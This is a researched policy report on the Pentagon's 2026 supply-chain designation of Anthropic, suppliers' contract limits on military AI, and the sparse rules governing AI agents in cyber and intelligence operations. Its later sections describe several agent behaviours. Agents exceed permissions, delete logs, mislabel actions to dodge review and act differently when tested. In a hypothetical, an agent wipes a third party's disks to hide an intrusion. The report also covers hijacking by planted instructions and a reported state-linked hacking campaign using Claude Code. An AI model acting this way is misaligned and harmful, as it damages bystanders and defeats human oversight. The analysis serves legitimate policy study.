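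On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the judges relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and its past refusals.

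Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism.

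The majority's reading makes sense for hidden changes, because a system that fails in battle does the same damage whatever the supplier's motive. It is harder to defend for a limit that the Pentagon read before signing. Trained refusals fall between the two, because the Pentagon can test for them but no test covers every request that soldiers will make.

The rulings can stand together because they apply different statutes. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports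 in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

### What Claude reportedly did in Venezuela and Iran

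The appeals court's April order confirms that the Pentagon has used Claude "in connection with various military operations" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The public has to rely on press reports for information about particular operations.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the raid is not publicly known. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. Press accounts linked this complaint to the Venezuela raid. The court did not name the operation in its account, and it left open whether the executive was worried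 about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of its technology, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

*The Washington Post* reported in March that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had used Claude in the Iran war to propose hundreds of targets, supply their coordinates and rank them by importance. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military acknowledged using AI and said people made the final decisions, but this acknowledgement does not confirm Claude's role. The war began the day after the president's order, so any use of Claude in it fell within the six-month phase-out.

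If people approved each target, neither operation would seem to have broken Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons. But that rule did not prevent Claude from ranking a thousand targets for an officer who had only seconds to look at each. To prevent that, a company would need to set a condition on the quality of human review, and it could not check compliance without seeing how the customer used the model.

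### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February, the day after the president's order against Anthropic. It listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Its contract allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

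The weapons clause adds almost nothing to existing rules, because it forbids only what other rules already forbid. Directive 3000.09 does not generally require a person to approve each target. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, citing the January 2023 version of the directive. This repeats the directive's testing rule, but including it in the contract gives OpenAI grounds to complain about a breach.

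OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and American contract law that this appears to be wrong. The wording supports them, at least on human control. The only date in the published weapons language is the one given for the directive in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to law and policy in general. If the Pentagon loosened its policy, the second limit would probably loosen too.

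The surveillance language is more restrictive. On 2 March the company published an addition stating that the Pentagon will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. American agencies have long bought such data, and the law restricts this only loosely. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that officials call accidental.

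In practice, OpenAI's protection comes mainly from running its models only in the cloud. It argues that a cloud-only system cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its link. But a program in the cloud could choose a target and send a connected drone to strike it, and CSIS wants Directive 3000.09 to cover this arrangement. OpenAI's filters and staff might catch that use if they could recognise it.

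Google's agreement reportedly resembles OpenAI's. *The Information* reported in April that it lets the government use the system for any lawful purpose and gives Google no veto over lawful operations. It reportedly also says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If so, the word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon the same discretion as its own directive does. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems, according to *Axios*. Neither company appears to have published its clauses.

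### The president's answer

The national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, addresses this question through procurement. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though waivers of up to one year are available.

The first rule deals with a real danger. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. An army should not discover during an attack that it needs a businessman's consent. Claude Gov already seems to meet this rule because, as the California court described it, Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the rule, since the company says it has full control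 over its safety software and can update its filters. The Pentagon could require advance approval of such updates, but then OpenAI could no longer tighten a filter as soon as it noticed misuse.

The second rule's scope depends on what counts as acting against the policy. Ending a contract with a company that keeps interfering with working systems is simply prudent. If the rule also covered a company that kept asking for limits during negotiations, suppliers would have a strong reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The waivers allow for the fact that an agency may depend on a supplier it wants to drop. The Pentagon was in this position when it gave itself six months to replace Claude.

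### Should a company have any say?

There are good reasons to deny companies a say over individual operations. Voters in a democracy can remove a government that uses force badly, but not a company's board. A supplier's rules can also change with its owners, its investors or its hopes of selling abroad. If five suppliers set five different limits, officers would have to know which company's model was behind each tool before using it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor with control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

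They are weaker reasons for accepting "all lawful uses" as a sufficient limit. The Pentagon's lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, usually in secret, and courts rarely review military operations. American law leaves most of the choice about autonomous weapons to a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A promise to act lawfully therefore gives a supplier little assurance about what the Pentagon will do next year.

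Suppliers also know things about their systems that customers may not. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That is a strong argument for requiring suppliers to disclose test results and unsuitable uses, but it does not by itself justify a veto. The Pentagon knows more about its missions, runs its own tests, and might reasonably accept a risk that a company would not. However, it needs testers to judge suppliers' warnings, and Hegseth has cut their number by half.

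One company's refusal will rarely prevent a use of AI, because a competitor can take the contract, as OpenAI did within a day. A refusal by every leading company would be much more effective, but a few executives would then be setting national policy. Congress could resolve much of this by deciding when a machine may select people as targets and whether agencies may analyse bought data in bulk. Suppliers would then have less reason to write their own limits into contracts.

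### Refusing a sale and keeping control

Declining to sell a product is different from controlling it after delivery. A company that declines to sell leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and normally shouldn't be punished for it. Defence and technology leaders made this distinction when defending Anthropic in an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, and added that supply-chain powers exist to stop foreign infiltration. Excluding a supplier that won't accept a contract's terms is ordinary purchasing, but Hegseth's announcement went far beyond that by forbidding unrelated companies to deal with Anthropic.

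Legal liability also depends on who has control. Suppose a company makes the recognition software for the munition that hit the ambulance, and knows the software fails in rain. If the company refuses to sell it, the company has no part in the strike, and the government is responsible for whatever it uses instead.

If the company's sales contract forbids using the software in the rain and the unit releases the munition in the rain anyway, the company can claim breach of contract. The ambulance crew's families are not parties to that contract and normally could not enforce it, but they could use the clause to prove that the ministry knew about the fault. The state would still be responsible for any violation of the law of war.

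Without such a clause, a company might be able to use the American legal defence for contractors if it handed over a fixed copy and disclosed the fault. If it hid the fault, it might have only the immunity for combat claims.

A company that hosts the software takes on more risk. If the company could see that it was raining and could have blocked the release, the families could argue that it shared control of the weapon. If it cut off the software during a battle and soldiers died, the ministry could claim for breach of contract. Staff who knowingly helped a unit commit a war crime could in principle face prosecution, wherever the software ran. NSPM-11 would remove most of these risks by taking away the supplier's power to switch off or change the system. The government would then have to find and correct the fault itself, and could not blame the supplier for failing to step in.

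## What rules cover software agents in intelligence and cyber operations?

Few public rules cover the goals that intelligence agencies and military cyber units can give an AI agent, such as finding a flaw in a foreign network. Yet the government's own rules are the main limit on what an agent may do once the supplier can no longer see or change the underlying model. This is a practical problem, because in 2026 AI developers' own agents reached external systems without authorisation.

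### What the main rules leave out

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", such as an agent that breaks into networks. It also does not cover systems that are not weapon systems, such as an agent that reads intercepts and drafts assessments. The directive does require designers to protect autonomous weapons from hackers.

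The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a broader exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. If an intelligence service lends its agent to the police for an ordinary criminal case, the Act applies to that use. The Act's preamble justifies the military exclusion partly by saying that international law is the more suitable framework. This justification is less persuasive because international law has no rules specific to agents.

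The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. It also lets states exempt activities that protect national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law. A software agent used by a civilian spy agency may therefore be covered only by duties that the state already had.

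Other law still applies. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. British intelligence agencies generally need a warrant, approved by a serving or former judge, to hack devices connected with Britain. These rules determine who must approve an operation and who must be told about it. They were written for human operators and don't specify how far an agent may depart from the plan when it finds an unexpected route to its target.

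### The framework that the United States withdrew

American agencies used to have more specific rules. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and his administration published an accompanying framework that prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as "high-impact". The framework required safeguards for high-impact uses, such as a risk assessment, realistic testing, trained operators and human oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive them.

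| Subject | Prohibited | Allowed with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights; inferring religion, race or politics from biometric data alone; inferring emotions without a lawful and justified reason | Identifying people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action |
| Decisions about people | Unlawful discrimination; unlawful limits on free speech or legal counsel; final decisions on immigration status | Labelling someone a terrorist or insider threat where this could affect their liberty or job; informing immigration decisions |
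| Intelligence reports | Circulating reports based solely on AI output without warning readers | Using AI as the only means of producing finished analysis |
| Use of force | Estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight; removing the human from the loop in a president's nuclear decisions | Autonomous weapons remained under Directive 3000.09 |
| Cyber operations | No specific ban | Malicious software whose AI can, without human oversight, rewrite code in risky ways, spread by itself or disrupt critical infrastructure |
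| Dangerous materials | No specific ban | Work on sensitive chemical or biological materials that could become weapons unintentionally |

Several of the prohibitions added little. Unlawful discrimination was already prohibited, and agencies could easily avoid some of the other prohibitions because of the word "solely". The entry on cyber operations was the most useful for software agents because it listed the main dangers. But it covered only software that acted without human oversight, so an agency might have avoided it by assigning someone to watch the software.

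On 5 June 2026, the White House rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" through NSPM-11. It ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the president's budget office to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* describes these as systems that process classified information or directly support military and intelligence missions. The policy must include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses, so copying them would restore many of the lost safeguards, although they were not written with self-spreading malware in mind.

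It is unclear whether the committee met the deadline. No public copy of the policy is known, and NSPM-11 does not require one. It also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so some of the rules would probably stay secret even if the main policy were published.

For now, the public text consists mostly of general duties, such as the ban on unlawful surveillance. EPIC objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. An agent that searches bulk data needs a precise rule on who is protected, because it may process thousands of people's records before anyone checks their nationality. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its public instructions. The definition covers malfunctions and data loss in AI systems but does not mention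 damage those systems do to somebody else's network.

A Pentagon instruction in effect since 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These requirements suit a programmer preparing a tool weeks ahead, but an agent that writes new code during an operation may have nobody available to review it. MeriTalk's article does not address that case.

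### Advice from the Five Eyes

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed public text on agents. The directorate wrote it with the American civilian cyber security agency CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and three other agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It advises governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, but does not bind them.

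**Access.** An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and its own cryptographic identity so that others can tell which agent acted. The agencies want systems to check permission at each request instead of once at start-up, and to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions. In one of their examples, staff give a software-updating agent broad access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because nothing prevents it from doing so.

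**Human approval.** People must approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators must decide which actions those are, because an agent that classifies its own actions could avoid review by calling them minor. If an agent takes 3,000 steps overnight and 1 per cent are high-impact, a supervisor has 30 decisions to make, which can be manageable. But if the agent does the classifying and labels a third of those 30 as minor, the supervisor never sees ten of them.

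Operators should record the agent's tool use, decisions and permission changes as well as its final output, and agents should have no write access to the logs. Deleting records should require human approval. The agencies admit that this is difficult because logs can be huge and repetitive, and agents can create further agents that operators do not see. The same prompt can also lead to different actions, so an investigator can't always reproduce an error by running the agent again.

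**Unexpected behaviour.** The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. An agent told to keep a system running might, for example, turn off security updates because they require a restart. Agents may also act differently when tested, which weakens any approval based on tests. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a harmless case in which an assistant booking gym classes in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the change.

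The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet they report in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". If so, some defence organisations are already using agents in ways the agencies advise against.

The advice also fits defensive work much better than hacking. An offensive agent's job may be to steal credentials, gain extra permissions and hide its traces, all of which the agencies treat as dangers. Its limits have to specify instead which networks it may enter, what effects it may cause there and when it must stop. An agent inside an isolated network may also be unable to ask for approval, like a drone whose link has been jammed. The safest default is then to do nothing further, which could mean abandoning the operation.

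Most of the six agencies belong to organisations that conduct signals intelligence, including the NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate, so they have the expertise to write rules for such operations. Any rules they have written for their own offensive agents are not public.

### What governments have disclosed

Governments mostly disclose projects and purchases, such as the Pentagon's network of agents for commanders and Cyber Command's agents for combining data. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations, but this does not show that any took place. On cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends live monitoring and a way to halt agents in its follow-up advice of July 2026.

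The best-known report of an agent used in a suspected state hacking operation comes from a company, Anthropic. In November 2025 it said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The agent's reports to its operators also included credentials that did not work. Anthropic could see the activity on its own service, but it did not publish enough technical evidence for outsiders to check who was behind it.

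No government appears to have acknowledged an operation in which its agent chose and attacked a network without human approval. The targets, what agents are permitted to do and how often an agent has exceeded its permissions are secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a target that knew an agent's limits could exploit them. But a government could publish the kinds of action that always need human approval without revealing any target.

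### An agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose a military cyber unit sends an agent to shut down an enemy server. Its orders restrict it to the enemy's network. The agent discovers that a company in a third country maintains the server, breaks into the company's systems to reach the server, and wipes the company's disks to hide the intrusion. A port that depends on the company closes for two days.

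The damage is probably attributable to the state, because members of its armed forces chose the goal and launched the agent. It is no defence that the agent departed from its instructions, since a state is responsible for its officers' acts even when they disobey orders.

The state's responsibility is less clear if the unit hired a contractor to run the agent. The International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles says that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally accept the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The state would still be responsible if it had effective control of the operation or if the break-in was incidental to the task. The break-in probably was incidental, because the agent entered the company's network to reach the assigned server. A state should not be able to escape responsibility by outsourcing the launch, but the victim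 would have to prove more than if the unit had run the agent itself.

An enemy could also hijack the agent and turn it against the port by planting instructions in a file it reads. The enemy would have directed the damage, so the state that launched the agent could argue that it is responsible only for failing to secure the agent. Telling a hijacking from an ordinary error would require the agent's logs.

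The third country must also identify an obligation that the state breached. France and Germany hold that a cyber operation can violate another country's sovereignty, and wiped disks and a closed port would strongly support such a claim. Britain does not accept that international law has a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. It relies mainly on the ban on intervention, which requires coercion, so the state might have caused serious damage by accident without breaking that rule. A claim would be harder still if the agent had only copied files, because international law has no general ban on spying.

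### Proving whose agent it was

If the third country cannot prove that a state launched the agent, it could rely on due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The court never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships.

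A similar argument could apply to a government that knew a harmful agent was operating from servers on its territory and did nothing. It would matter especially for private developers, whose agents' conduct is not normally attributable to a state. But governments disagree about whether this duty, known as due diligence, is binding in cyberspace, and UN members have endorsed it there only as a voluntary norm. The duty also depends on the government knowing about the agent, and an agent that moves between rented servers in five countries within an hour may be gone before any of their governments learns of it.

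Technical evidence can mislead investigators. They often link attacks by finding similar code, but an agent can write new code for each target. It can also use stolen credentials, so its actions appear to come from someone else. The Five Eyes agencies warn that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent caused an error. If the agent runs on a commercial service, the supplier may have useful records, as Anthropic did in 2025. If a government runs its own copy of a model, it can keep all the records itself.

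A victim state also takes a legal risk when it retaliates with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, because it becomes the wrongdoer if it has blamed the wrong country.

A state may face few consequences for a cyberattack even when other governments are confident that it was responsible, as with the NotPetya malware of 2017. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but spread automatically to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House later put at more than $10 billion. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later, and Russia denied it. No state appears to have taken Russia to an international court over the damage. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, so investigators could study how it was built to spread. To tell whether a software agent had followed its orders, they would also need those orders and the agent's log, which the state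 that launched it would probably hold.
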